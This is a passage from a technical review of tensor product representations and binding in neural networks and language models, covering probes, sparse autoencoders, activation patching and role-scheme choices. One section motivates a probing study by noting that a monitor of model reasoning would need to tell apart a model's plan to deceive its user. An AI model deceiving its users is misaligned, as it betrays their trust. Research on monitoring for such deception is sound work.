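$$E(2\,5\,7) - E(2\,1\,7) = M\,\mathrm{flatten}\big((f_5 - f_1) \otimes r_2\big)$$

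The right-hand side doesn't contain 2 or 7, so changing 3 1 0 to 3 5 0 produces the same difference, and 2 1 7 − 3 1 0 + 3 5 0 must give 2 5 7.

If two sequences *X* and *Y* differ in several places, the difference is a sum over the set *S* of roles where they differ:

$$E(Y) - E(X) = M\,\mathrm{flatten}\Big(\sum_{s \in S} (f_{Y,s} - f_{X,s}) \otimes r_s\Big)$$

The formula also gives a way to build analogies. Zhang and McCoy computed the difference from the TPDN and added it to the network's own vector for the first sequence, so the network had to process one input instead of three. This predicted the fourth item at least as well as the usual method on both sequences and sentences. It sometimes did better, probably because the usual method combines three of the network's own vectors, each with its own deviations from a TPR.

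### Probes built without training

Unbinding is a linear operation, so a fitted TPDN should imply a linear probe for every role. To build one, Zhang and McCoy undo *b* and *M* to recover the tensor product, apply the unbinding vector *u* for the chosen role, and compare the result with every filler vector. Combining the three steps gives the weights

$$W = F\,(u^\top \otimes I)\,M^{+}$$

where *F* holds the filler vectors as rows, *I* is the identity matrix and *M*⁺ is a pseudoinverse of *M*. No classifier has to learn anything from labelled examples.

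These constructed probes came close to trained ones in most cases. For ModernBERT, an embedding model, they identified the subject correctly 90% of the time, compared with 99% for trained probes. For EmbeddingGemma, both kinds scored above 99% on every role. At one position in the LSTM networks, the constructed probe scored ten points higher than the trained one, so some of the trained probes probably fell short of the best possible accuracy.

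Computing *M*⁺ requires a damping constant, and Zhang and McCoy report that the right value is crucial. They searched for the value that best recovered the known tensor products of 128 inputs, so the construction did use some labelled data. In one experiment, the inverse recovered the tensor product from the TPDN's own vectors but not from the network's, although the two sets of vectors were closely correlated. *M* had shrunk many directions almost to nothing, and inverting a map that shrinks a direction to a hundredth of its size magnifies any small deviation in that direction a hundredfold. Zhang and McCoy offer no principled account of why damping usually solves this problem.

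The most informative results are the ones where the probes failed. In the GRU trained to reverse six numbers, a trained linear probe identified the first number only 59% of the time and the constructed probe 57%, compared with 5% for guessing. Yet the decoder got 99.96% of whole sequences right when given the TPDN's vectors. Csordás and colleagues had reported in 2024 that recurrent networks can store sequences in nonlinear form, and Zhang and McCoy take their own result as evidence that TPRs can describe what linear probes miss.

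But their derivation suggests the opposite. The network's vector has 256 entries, enough for all 120 combinations of number and position to have independent vectors. If it followed such a TPR exactly, a linear probe would read every position perfectly. The probes' failure therefore suggests that the real vectors deviate from the fitted TPR by more than the first number's own contribution. The decoder works with or without these deviations, so substitution accuracy doesn't reveal them.

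### Sparse autoencoders and activation patching

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's vector as a combination of a few features from a long learned list, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. Zhang and McCoy built a sparse autoencoder from each TPDN, giving it one feature for every word in every role that word can take, 159 in total. Each feature's weights come from the same inversion and unbinding used for the probes, followed by a dot product with one filler vector.

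They compared these with sparse autoencoders trained to match each feature to a known word and role. Feature quality is the chance that a feature responds more strongly to a sentence containing its concept than to one without it.

| Model | R² of the TPDN | R², trained autoencoder | R², constructed | Quality, trained | Quality, constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.940 | 0.968 | 0.929 | 99.99% | 99.77% |
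| EmbeddingGemma | 0.916 | 0.987 | 0.968 | 97.26% | 99.98% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.900 | 0.965 | 0.916 | 99.40% | 99.53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.705 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 99.78% | 94.92% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.644 | 0.989 | 0.982 | 99.85% | 99.32% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.742 | 0.991 | 0.985 | 99.45% | 99.92% |

The TPDNs for the three language models leave 26% to 36% of the variation unexplained. Only the subject, verb and object change between sentences, and these TPDNs were large enough to assign unrelated vectors to all 159 word-role pairs. So unless training stopped short of the best fit, the unexplained variation must come from words whose contribution depends on the other words.

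For OLMo, the constructed autoencoder reproduces 98% of the variation, although the TPDN it comes from captures only 64%. The TPDN builds the vector from the words alone, while the autoencoder starts with the real vector and reconstructs it from measurements along 159 directions. The autoencoder can have a high R² whenever the vectors vary mostly along those directions, even if the words don't combine additively, so its R² is poor evidence for a TPR.

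Activation patching tests the language model's own behaviour. Zhang and McCoy gave a model *the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the* and let it continue, normally with *actor*. They then replaced one vector, at one layer and one token, with the vector from the same prompt about a linguist, and measured how far the answer moved towards *linguist*. A TPR predicts that the two vectors differ by

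$$M\,\mathrm{flatten}\big((f_{\text{linguist}} - f_{\text{actor}}) \otimes r_{\text{subject}}\big)$$

so one can compute the patch without running the model on the second prompt. They fitted a TPDN at each layer and compared computed and ordinary patches at every layer and token. The effects correlated at 0.9998 or higher in OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. In both versions the effective position moves from the subject in early layers to the last token in late ones.

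This is the strongest of the four results. It extends causal tests of fitted vectors beyond GPT-OSS, the only large model that McCoy, Soulos and colleagues used in their editing experiments, though the tests used only one sentence frame and changed a single word.

### Whether a derivation counts as evidence

Zhang and McCoy argue that if one structure explains why several methods work, their success is evidence for that structure. The argument has some force, since neither analogies nor computed patches would work on a network that gave each sentence an arbitrary vector. But an observation favours TPRs over a rival hypothesis only if the rival doesn't predict it too.

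The atomic account predicts all four. If *v*(5, second) is an unrelated vector that stands for the number 5 in second place, the difference in the analogy is *v*(5, second) − *v*(1, second), whatever the other numbers are. A patch works the same way, with *v*(linguist, subject) − *v*(actor, subject). If the vectors *v* are linearly independent, a linear probe can read each of them. The constructed autoencoder, with one feature for each word in each role, is practically the atomic account. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues themselves write that the linear representation hypothesis already unifies analogies, linear probes and sparse autoencoders.

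Zhang and McCoy note that the constructed probes reuse the same filler vectors for every position, and take the probes' success as a sign that the network shares them too. The Othello case shows why this doesn't follow. In the TPDNs for number sequences, the 20 fillers and nine roles all have vectors of length 64, so *M* can send each filler-role combination to an unrelated vector. The inverse of *M* would still return the shared filler vectors that the TPDN started from. Like OthelloGPT's probe at length 64, a TPDN of this size can rewrite any atomic code as a TPR.

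Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe the general mistake, which the neuroscientist Jörn Diedrichsen named the feature fallacy. People commit it when they treat a model's success as confirmation of its particular features, even though other features would predict the same data. The atomic and TPR accounts make different predictions only when a TPDN has to handle a combination that was missing from the data used to fit it. If *artist* is only ever an object in those data, a TPR gives a basis for guessing its vector as a subject, but the atomic account doesn't. Zhang and McCoy ran experiments of this kind, as did McCoy, Soulos and colleagues.

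## Binding that does not take this form, or was not found

Researchers failed to fit a TPDN to two of the networks discussed so far, the bidirectional digit copier and the sentence encoder Skip-thought. A failed fit doesn't show what a network does instead, but researchers using other methods to study binding have described some alternatives in detail. Some of these conflict with one part of the tensor product account, and others apply to a situation where a network doesn't need tensor products.

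### Onion codes in small recurrent networks

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The network reads the whole sequence before writing it out, so its hidden state must hold all of it. As it writes, it receives the token it has just written at each step. They varied the hidden state from 48 to 1,024 numbers. The two smallest networks repeated 95% and 97% of the test sequences correctly, and the others nearly all of them.

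With 30 symbols and nine positions there are 270 combinations, and 64 numbers can't give each of them an independent vector. The smallest networks instead store a token's position in the size of its vector, which has the same direction wherever the token occurs but is smaller at each later position.

Suppose A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1), and the three positions of a string multiply these vectors by 1, 0.4 and 0.16. The string ABB then becomes

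$$(1, 0) + 0.4\,(0, 1) + 0.16\,(0, 1) = (1,\ 0.56)$$

To decode the vector, the network first picks the token that dominates it, A. Subtracting A leaves (0, 0.56), so the next token is B. Subtracting 0.4 times B leaves (0, 0.16), so the last token is also B. Because the factor 0.4 is less than one half, the later tokens together can never outweigh the current one. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the decoder peels off one layer at a time.

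The eight strings of three letters have these vectors:

| String | AAA | AAB | ABA | ABB | BAA | BAB | BBA | BBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 1.56 | 1.40 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Second entry | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.40 | 1.56 |

All eight points lie on one line, and a linear probe can only cut that line at one place. One cut is enough to read the first letter, because the strings that begin with A are all on one side. The third letter alternates from point to point, so the best cut classifies five of the eight strings correctly. The vector still contains the third letter, and a decoder given the first two letters can read it easily.

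### Which networks use it

The researchers first noticed the pattern in the GRU's update gates, which control how much of each new token enters the hidden state. When the hidden state has 64 numbers, the gates all close together, gradually, as the sequence goes on. When it has 1,024, different groups of gates close sharply at different positions, so each position has its own part of the hidden state.

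They then tried to replace single tokens inside the hidden state. Two of their methods look for linear subspaces, one for each token or one for each pair of neighbouring tokens, and swap the contents of a subspace between two sequences. The third assumes an onion. It learns a vector *e* for every token and a scale *s*ⱼ for every position *j*, and changes the hidden state *h* to

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b$$

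where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and *g*, γ, β and *b* are learned. The last row of the table shows how often a linear probe recovered the whole sequence at once.

| Size of the hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear edit, single tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear edit, pairs of tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
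| Onion edit | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Only the onion edit works on the networks with 48 and 64 numbers. Csordás and colleagues count the network with 128 numbers as having linear representations, but it looks more like an intermediate case, because the single-token edit fails on it and the pair edit works only about half the time.

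The onion edit also works on the large networks, whose codes are linear. The researchers suggest that its scales can imitate sharply closing gates well enough because each entry of the vector has its own decay rate. Success with the onion edit is therefore evidence of an onion code only where linear edits and probes fail.

### What an onion does to a tensor product account

The onion code in the example is a TPR, though it can look like a counterexample. Its hidden state is a sum of fillers, each multiplied by a number that depends only on its position. These numbers, 1, 0.4 and 0.16, are role vectors with one entry each. The learned version, *s*ⱼ ⊙ *e*, is an elementwise product, which a linearly-transformed TPR can reproduce exactly because the table *f* ⊗ *r* contains all the products of matching entries. The toy vectors also satisfy the identities expected of a TPR. For example, AAB −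 AAA + BAA gives (0.40, 1.16), which is BAB.

Unbinding fails because no unbinding vector exists when the roles are all multiples of the same number. Zhang and McCoy's hypothesis concerns only the sum of products, so an onion network would satisfy it, although the linear probes they derive from TPRs would not work on that network. Csordás and colleagues target a different claim, the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts only as directions, and their result is a counterexample to it.

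A TPDN could still fail on an onion in practice. Its training minimises squared error, and with a factor of 0.4 the ninth token is about 0.0007 times the size of the first, so losing it would add less than a millionth of the squared error that losing the first would. The TPDN could explain nearly all the variation in the vectors and still get the end of every long sequence wrong.

Nobody seems to have fitted a TPDN to these particular networks, but the letter-copying GRUs of McCoy, Soulos and colleagues are similar. They also had vectors of 64 numbers and received their previous outputs, and TPDNs with bidirectional roles fitted them almost perfectly. However, their lists had at most six letters, and the researchers did not check whether the vectors were onions. Zhang and McCoy's reversing GRU may have had something like an onion, since linear probes often misread its first number, which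 comes out last and would be the innermost layer.

The onion representation depends on the decoder receiving its own outputs, which it needs in order to remove each token from the stored sequence after producing it. When Csordás and colleagues stopped feeding the GRUs their outputs, those with 64 hidden units stored the sequence in a linear form, and a linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences instead of 1%. An onion is therefore an unlikely explanation for the bidirectional networks that copied digits, because their decoders didn't receive their own outputs either.

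Csordás and colleagues point out that an onion only suits tasks that read a sequence in order or in reverse, and that they tested only GRUs. A follow-up on how neural models encode the phonemes (speech sounds) of a word, *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026), found the predicted decline in vector size from the first position onwards. But a "spiral" model, which also rotates each phoneme's vector according to its position, did about as well as the onion over the first few positions and much better from the fourth. Rotating and shrinking a vector are both linear operations, so a linearly-transformed TPR can also represent a spiral code. Unlike an onion, a spiral code gives the later positions their own directions.

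### Marking which things belong together

Much of the work on binding in language models addresses a different question from the TPDN studies. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) give the example of a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer that Bob lives in Bangkok and not Paris, the model must have connected Bob to Thailand somewhere in its vectors.

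Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives each pair a mark, which they call a binding ID, and adds a vector for that mark to the vectors of both members:

$$E_{\text{Bob}} = f(\text{Bob}) + b(1), \qquad E_{\text{Thailand}} = f'(\text{Thailand}) + b'(1)$$

*Alice* and *France* have the mark 0. To answer the question, the model looks for the country with the same mark as Bob.

They tested this on LLaMA-30b. They estimated the difference between the marks 0 and 1 by averaging over 500 contexts. They then swapped the two people's marks by adding this difference to Alice's vector and subtracting it from Bob's. If the account is right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok. Its accuracy on the original questions fell from at least 99% to at most 1%. Swapping the countries' marks instead had the same effect, and swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%. Adding random vectors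 of the same size had almost no effect.

The marks are not the tokens' literal positions. When the researchers altered the position information that attention uses, so that Alice and Bob appeared to have traded places, the answers hardly changed. The marks also transferred between tasks. Marks estimated from a task about favourite foods gave 80% accuracy in three-way choices about capitals, compared with about 33% for guessing.

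### Why addition is enough here

Adding a mark to a word would be useless if the model had to store everything in one vector:

$$f(\text{Alice}) + b(0) + f(\text{Bob}) + b(1) \;=\; f(\text{Alice}) + b(1) + f(\text{Bob}) + b(0)$$

Adding the vectors for Alice, Bob and their marks gives the same sum if the two names swap marks. The hidden state of a recurrent network, or the period's vector at the end of a sentence, therefore needs a code in which a word's contribution changes with its position, such as a tensor product. In a Transformer, Alice and Bob have separate vectors, and the model never has to add them together. *f*(Bob) and *b*(1) are already bound because they are in the same vector.

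Binding IDs therefore fall outside the tensor product account more than they contradict it. But a TPDN that represents a token's vector as a single filler in a single role would fit Feng and Steinhardt's sum perfectly. If every filler vector and role vector has one extra entry equal to 1, the table *f* ⊗ *r* contains *f* and *r* themselves, and the linear map *M* can add them up. So the close fits to the ordinary Transformer's letter vectors don't show that it multiplies anything. Only fits to vectors that hold several pairs at once can show that.

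Feng and Steinhardt found an exception to binding IDs. When a multiple-choice question lists its options before the text to classify, such as *A: Negative* and *C: Positive*, a 13-billion-parameter model stores each letter together with its option at the end of the option's text. Copying the vectors of two tokens from one prompt to another changed the letters that the model attached to the options, even though the tokens themselves, the end of *Negative* or *Positive* and the space after it, were identical in both prompts. Here one vector holds both the letter and the option, and nobody has tested whether it combines them by addition, multiplication or something else.

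### Order, and what replaces it in the middle

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, studied what information the marks carry. Their prompts list seven objects in seven boxes and end with an unfinished sentence such as *Box Z contains the*. In one prompt, Box Z comes first and holds the coffee, followed by Box M with a stone and Box H with a map. They found the directions along which the vectors of the box labels vary most in several models, including Llama 2 and Pythia. In the middle layers, the position of the vectors along one of these directions follows the order in which the boxes appeared.

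Moving the vector for *Z* along this direction changes the answer. In one example from Llama 2, one step made the model answer *stone* and two steps made it answer *map*, as predicted. Three steps gave *map* again, four gave *string* (the fifth object), and five and six gave the sixth and seventh objects. Dai and colleagues suggest that answers repeat and skip because each place in the order occupies a range of values on the line instead of a single point. They had to choose the layer, the length of a step and the strength of the edit, so this is a less strict test than constituent surgery.

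This code uses the order of a pair as something like a role, but all the roles lie along a line. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) also describes a small subspace that indexes which entity stands in which relation. Edits within that subspace still changed the model's answers after the researchers shuffled the text.

Order alone is not enough in longer lists, as Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger found in *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025). Across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and ten binding tasks, retrieval by position worked well for pairs near the start or the end of the context but became unreliable in the middle. They describe two further mechanisms that fill the gap. In the example with Alice and Bob, suppose the question is who lives in the capital of Thailand:

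- With the positional mechanism, the model looks for the person in the second pair.
- With the lexical mechanism, it looks for the person whose vector carries a trace of *Thailand*.
- With the reflexive mechanism, it follows a pointer to the token *Bob* itself.

Feng and Steinhardt's main experiments had only two pairs, so there was no middle pair on which the positional mechanism could fail. The lexical mechanism looks more like a TPR than a binding ID does. If Bob's vector records its partner, then *Thailand* acts as a contextual role, as neighbouring letters do in Wickelroles. But *Mixing Mechanisms* concerns how a model finds an answer, which doesn't settle how the vectors combine the two words. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues make the same distinction between this research and their own, which is about how a network represents a structured input.

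### Looking for roles in the part that becomes words

The experiment in *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a negative result on roles. It examines a small part of a language model's vectors that Gurnee and colleagues (2026) identified and called a workspace. For every token in the vocabulary, one can estimate the direction in the model's vectors that makes the model more likely to output that token later. The workspace part of a vector is the closest approximation to it that uses only a few of these directions. This part accounts for 6% to 7% of the variation in the vectors, and people can read it because each direction is labeled with a word.

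This makes it attractive for monitoring a model's reasoning before the model answers. But a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model, and a monitor would need to distinguish them. Dawlah and colleagues therefore tested whether the workspace records who does something (the agent) and to whom it is done (the patient).

They built 600 sets of four sentences for each of three models. In one set, the question is *Who treated someone?*, and the score compares the probabilities of the answers *doctor* and *lawyer*, with a positive value favouring *doctor*:

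| Sentence | Doctor's role | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | agent | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | agent | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | patient | −2.38 |

For each role, the doctor comes first in one sentence and second in the other, so averaging the two removes the effect of word order.

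They then trained linear probes to read the role from the last token's vector, at a layer about three quarters of the way through the model. Because any small slice of a large vector loses information, they included a control that used a random subspace with as many dimensions as the workspace part had directions. Guessing gives 0.50.

| Read from | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
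| Full vector | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Full vector without the workspace | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| Workspace | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The workspace scores less than two points below the random subspace in both Gemma models. The gap between the workspace and the second row is far larger, which shows that nearly all the readable information about roles lies outside the workspace.

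### The quadratic probe

A linear probe can miss a role in a tensor product. Unbinding recovers the filler when the role is known, and the role when the filler is known. If a probe has to find the role for any filler, the sign of its answer can depend on the word, and it may have to multiply entries of the vector together. Dawlah and colleagues therefore added a quadratic probe, which receives the entries and the products of pairs of entries. On the noun's vector, it scored 0.522 on Qwen's workspace and 0.449 on Gemma-3-12B's, again below the random subspace.

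This makes a hidden product code in the workspace less likely but doesn't rule it out. The nonlinear probes used 2,048 random features, while a vector with 5,120 entries has about 13 million pairwise products. The probes would probably detect a code spread over the whole vector but could miss one confined to a few entries.

The high scores for the full vector are not evidence for a TPR either, because the probe had trained on sentences about the same two people. When Dawlah and colleagues left one pair, such as *driver* and *passenger*, out of training and tested on it, accuracy at the noun fell to about 0.6 for the full vector and 0.51 or 0.52 for the workspace. At the last token, accuracy was below chance for every source, which they attribute to the probing setup. A role vector shared by all nouns should help the probe with new nouns, but it did so only weakly for the full vector.

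### Pushing and removing

The researchers also added a direction for "agent" to the noun's vector. On Gemma-3-12B, this made the model more likely to name that noun, and subtracting the direction made it less likely. But the effect was about the same whether the noun was the agent or the patient of the sentence, and any difference was no larger than when they added or subtracted the direction of a noun that wasn't in the sentence. The intervention therefore changed which answer the model favoured without changing which noun it treated as the agent.

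This part of the null result is weak. Dawlah and colleagues checked their editing method by trying to swap one person for another, such as *doctor* for *nurse*, and this failed in all three models. They acknowledge that their pushes may have been too weak to reach the binding. The pushes were also unlikely to do much because they acted on one token at only one layer, and the role edits in GPT-OSS worked much less well when they were limited to the word's own token.

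Finally, they deleted the ten most active workspace directions from the noun's vector and asked the role question again. To measure general damage, they also asked which person matches a professional cue. The damage in this table is the share of the model's margin lost on the role question minus the share lost on the second question.

| Model | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Damage to roles | Damage from random directions |
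|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.883 | 0.736 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.990 | 0.740 | 0.275 | 0.006 |

They count only Gemma-3-27B-IT as a positive case, and the result held with three versions of the method for finding the directions. They exclude Gemma-3-12B because performance also fell on the other question and the two questions were not equally difficult at the start. That is a fair reason not to claim an effect, but they also call the model a clean negative, which is hard to justify with a figure of 0.273. Even in Gemma-3-27B-IT, the damage doesn't show that the workspace stores roles, since a model may need those directions to answer a question about roles without using them to record who did what.

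The null result also depends on which concepts were in the workspace. The most active directions were a mix of noise and grammatical terms such as *noun*, *Passive* and *pronoun*. If the doctor and the lawyer were not among the few concepts present, there was nothing to attach a role to, and a sentence whose content the model needs to use might give a different result.

None of this tests how the roles are encoded. Dawlah and colleagues fitted no TPR, and their probes found the roles in the roughly 93% of the variation that they set aside. At most, their result limits where a tensor product structure could sit. One of the TPDNs that McCoy, Soulos and colleagues fitted to Gemma-3-27b's period vectors was at about the same depth, so one could test this directly by fitting a TPDN at that layer and measuring how much of each word-role vector falls inside the workspace.

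## Which roles and fillers to posit, and what a fit cannot identify

Researchers used methods other than the TPDN to find most of the alternatives to a tensor product code, such as marks added to single tokens. A TPDN alone could not have revealed them, because the analyst chooses the fillers, the roles and the form of the sum before fitting. These choices limit what we can conclude from a good score, and even more so from a bad one.

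### Three codes that fail the same test

Suppose three networks store strings of one or two letters, each A or B, as a single number:

| Code | A | B | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeral (A is the digit 1, B is the digit 2) | 1 | 2 | 11 | 12 | 21 | 22 |
| Bonus (the same, plus 100 for two equal letters) | 1 | 2 | 111 | 12 | 21 | 122 |
| Arbitrary | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

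Each row has six different numbers, so a decoder could recover the string from any of these codes. Under left-to-right roles, adding a B at the end must change the number by the same amount whatever the first letter is, so AB − A must equal BB − B. The two differences are 11 and 20 for the numeral code, 11 and 120 for the bonus code, and −1 and 3 for the arbitrary code, so a left-to-right TPDN fails on all three, but for different reasons. The numeral code is an exact TPR with right-to-left roles, where the last letter's value is multiplied by one and the previous letter's by ten. The bonus code follows a rule, but what a letter contributes depends on its neighbour, while the arbitrary code has no structure.

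Right-to-left roles require AB − B to equal AA − A. Only the numeral code meets this requirement. Wickelroles fit the other two codes perfectly, so they can't distinguish between them. In a two-letter string, a letter and its neighbours identify the whole string, so the TPDN can give each string whatever number the code assigns it.

A TPDN can reproduce any set of vectors, from any network, if every input has its own role. For digit strings of up to six digits, this would take 1,111,110 roles. The claim that a network uses a TPR can therefore be wrong only if it specifies a role scheme with far fewer roles than inputs.

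McCoy, Linzen and colleagues listed three possible explanations for their poor fits. The network may use a role scheme they did not try, its code may not be a TPR, or it may have no robust structure. The toy codes suggest that the first two explanations overlap, since the bonus code is a TPR if neighbours are allowed as roles but not if only positions are. The third is easier to exclude if the network handles new inputs correctly. ROLE learns its own roles, so it depends less on the analyst's list, but a poor fit from ROLE could still mean that its training failed.

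### Tokens as fillers

Researchers also choose the fillers, although in all the TPDN experiments these are the input tokens. In GPT-OSS, the minus sign in −6 is a separate token, so McCoy, Soulos and colleagues take 6 as the filler and record the sign in its role. They could instead have taken −6 as a single filler in the role "second number". In their analysis 6 and −6 share a filler vector, whereas in the alternative −6 has its own vector, which need not be closer to the vector for 6 than to the vector for 3. If the vectors are long enough for the TPDN to store every filler-role pair in full, both analyses fit equally well.

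The experiments also used only fillers and roles from fixed lists, but TPRs can be more general. A word can have a weighted blend of two roles, and a filler can itself be a TPR. For example, the filler of the subject role in *the clever doctor helped the lawyer* could be a smaller TPR for *the clever doctor*.

*Recursive Binding on a Budget* (Pence, Yamada and Singh, 2026) points out that nesting makes the tensor grow quickly. Each further level multiplies its size by the length of a role vector, so trees of depth five with vectors of 128 entries need about 3 × 10¹⁰ numbers. The longest vectors in the seven language models have 5,376 entries.

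The TPDN experiments avoid this growth by giving each word one role that describes its place in the sentence, such as "adjective of the subject". The scheme doesn't connect that role to "adjective of the object", so any similarity between them has to be learned in the fit. A poor fit with such roles isn't evidence against nested or blended TPRs.

### Rich schemes absorb poor ones

A good fit is ambiguous for a different reason. Recall that a bidirectional TPDN becomes a left-to-right one if all roles with the same left-hand distance *i* share a vector *r*ᵢ:

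$$r_{(i,j)} = r_i \ \text{ for every } j \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} f_i \otimes r_{(i,\,n-1-i)} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} f_i \otimes r_i$$

So if a network uses exactly left-to-right roles, bidirectional roles fit it perfectly, even though the network ignores the distance from the end.

The GPT-OSS experiment probably contains a more extreme case. At the first of the 25 layers, before any processing, a token's vector depends only on which token it is, since GPT-OSS adds no position vector. The winning scheme for the code task has 3,771 roles, but it can still fit these vectors if every role for an earlier token has the zero vector and all the other roles share one vector. The scheme could therefore fit this layer perfectly even though the network encodes no roles there. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues used the same scheme at every layer and acknowledge that different layers probably encode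 different parts of it. Their fits therefore can't show at which layer the structure appears.

Failed fits are more informative than successful ones because one failure can rule out several role schemes. Bidirectional roles can imitate left-to-right, right-to-left and bag-of-words roles, so if bidirectional roles fail and the fitting procedure worked properly, the other three must fail too. So it makes sense to fit the richest scheme first.

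As a remedy, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues suggest paring down a successful TPDN until any further cut would harm its accuracy. They leave this to future work and refer readers to McCoy's 2022 dissertation for discussion. They aimed to find some TPR that fits closely, even if a simpler one would also do so.

One way to reduce the number of roles is to merge two of them, refit the TPDN and keep the merger if substitution accuracy holds. With 21 roles there are 210 pairs to try in the first round, and merging all the way down to a single role takes at most 1,540 fits, which would take little compute for networks this small. But there are about 475 trillion ways to group 21 roles, so a search that merges one pair at a time might miss the simplest grouping that preserves accuracy.

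The analyst also has to decide how much lost accuracy counts as harm. In the digit-copying network, merging the roles by their left-hand distance lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points, and one could argue either way about whether the distance from the end belongs in the description. With the 1,130 roles needed to fit GPT-OSS on passivization, the first round would have 637,885 pairs to consider. The search would need a shortcut, such as merging two roles only if the same words contribute nearly the same vectors in both.

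### More roles do not guarantee a better fit

Even if rich schemes can imitate poor ones, having more roles does not guarantee a better fit. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues support this with comparisons in which the larger scheme fit worse. On the letter lists, 21 bidirectional roles fit better than 729 Wickelroles throughout, although with role vectors of length 20 the bidirectional scheme has only 420 adjustable numbers and the Wickelrole scheme has 14,580. On the lists of nouns, 12 bidirectional roles fit better than 301 predecessor roles.

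These TPDNs were scored on lists they had not seen in training, so memorising the training lists would not have helped. A scheme with many roles may even be at a disadvantage, because each role vector has fewer examples to learn from. In the lists of nouns, a bidirectional role has about 25 times as many examples as a predecessor role. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how much data each role had rather than the structure of the vectors.

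Wickelroles also don't always determine the list. AAABAA and AABAAA contain the same letters with the same neighbours, so they have the same Wickelrole TPR. (The paper's own example, AABAA and AAABAA, must be a misprint, because the longer list has an additional A between two other As.) Such collisions need a lot of repetition, which is rare in random lists of letters, so they can't explain much of the difference. Left-to-right and right-to-left roles avoid both problems, since each scheme has six roles and determines the list, but the two often score very differently on the same network.

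The comparisons show that extra parameters of the wrong kind don't help. But neither Wickelroles nor predecessor roles can imitate a positional scheme, so the comparisons don't measure how much a large scheme gains when it can imitate the true one. Such a gain is still a concern for the grammar tasks in GPT-OSS, and the swapped edits, which covered two of those tasks, are better evidence than the fits.

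### What the linear map hides

A TPDN multiplies the flattened tensor product by a matrix *M*, and without that step no TPDN fitted the digit-reversing network in 2019. Besides adjusting the size, *M* can compensate for the order in which the network's units are numbered, which a bare TPR depends on. In the two-letter example from the beginning of the report, B in the second position gives the table with rows (1, 1) and (3, 3), or (1, 1, 3, 3) when flattened. Swapping the second and fourth units, along with their connections, leaves the network's behavior unchanged but turns the vector into (1, 3, 3, 1), which folds back into rows (1, 3) and (3, 1). No filler and role vector can produce this table, since the rows of a product table are always multiples of each other.

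The same tests show that fillers need fewer dimensions than roles. Short role vectors hurt the fit badly, but filler vectors of length 3 still gave a substitution accuracy of 0.82 when the role vectors had length 20. The fillers are ten digits, and their vectors only have to differ enough for the decoder to tell them apart.

As with the Othello probe, the data no longer determine the fitted vectors once the map is included. *M* can undo any rotation or stretching of the filler vectors, so a similarity between the learned vectors for 3 and 4 need not reflect anything in the network. The contribution of a single pair is also undetermined. Every list has a first digit, so adding the same vector to the contributions of all ten digits in first position and subtracting it from the constant *b* leaves every output unchanged. The difference between the contributions of two fillers in the same role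 stays the same, because the added vector cancels. Constituent surgery uses these differences when it exchanges one filler for another.

The map also hides the binding operation. Vector symbolic architectures are a family of schemes that also bind fillers to roles, but keep the result as short as the vectors that went into it. One of them, holographic reduced representations, binds with circular convolution. For vectors with three entries, numbered from 0, the result *c* is

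$$c_0 = f_0r_0 + f_1r_2 + f_2r_1, \qquad c_1 = f_0r_1 + f_1r_0 + f_2r_2, \qquad c_2 = f_0r_2 + f_1r_1 + f_2r_0$$

The nine products are the nine cells of the table *f* ⊗ *r*, and each cell appears in exactly one sum. A fixed matrix of zeros and ones can therefore do the adding:

$$c = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0&0&1&0&1&0 \\ 0&1&0&1&0&0&0&0&1 \\ 0&0&1&0&1&0&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix} \mathrm{flatten}(f \otimes r)$$

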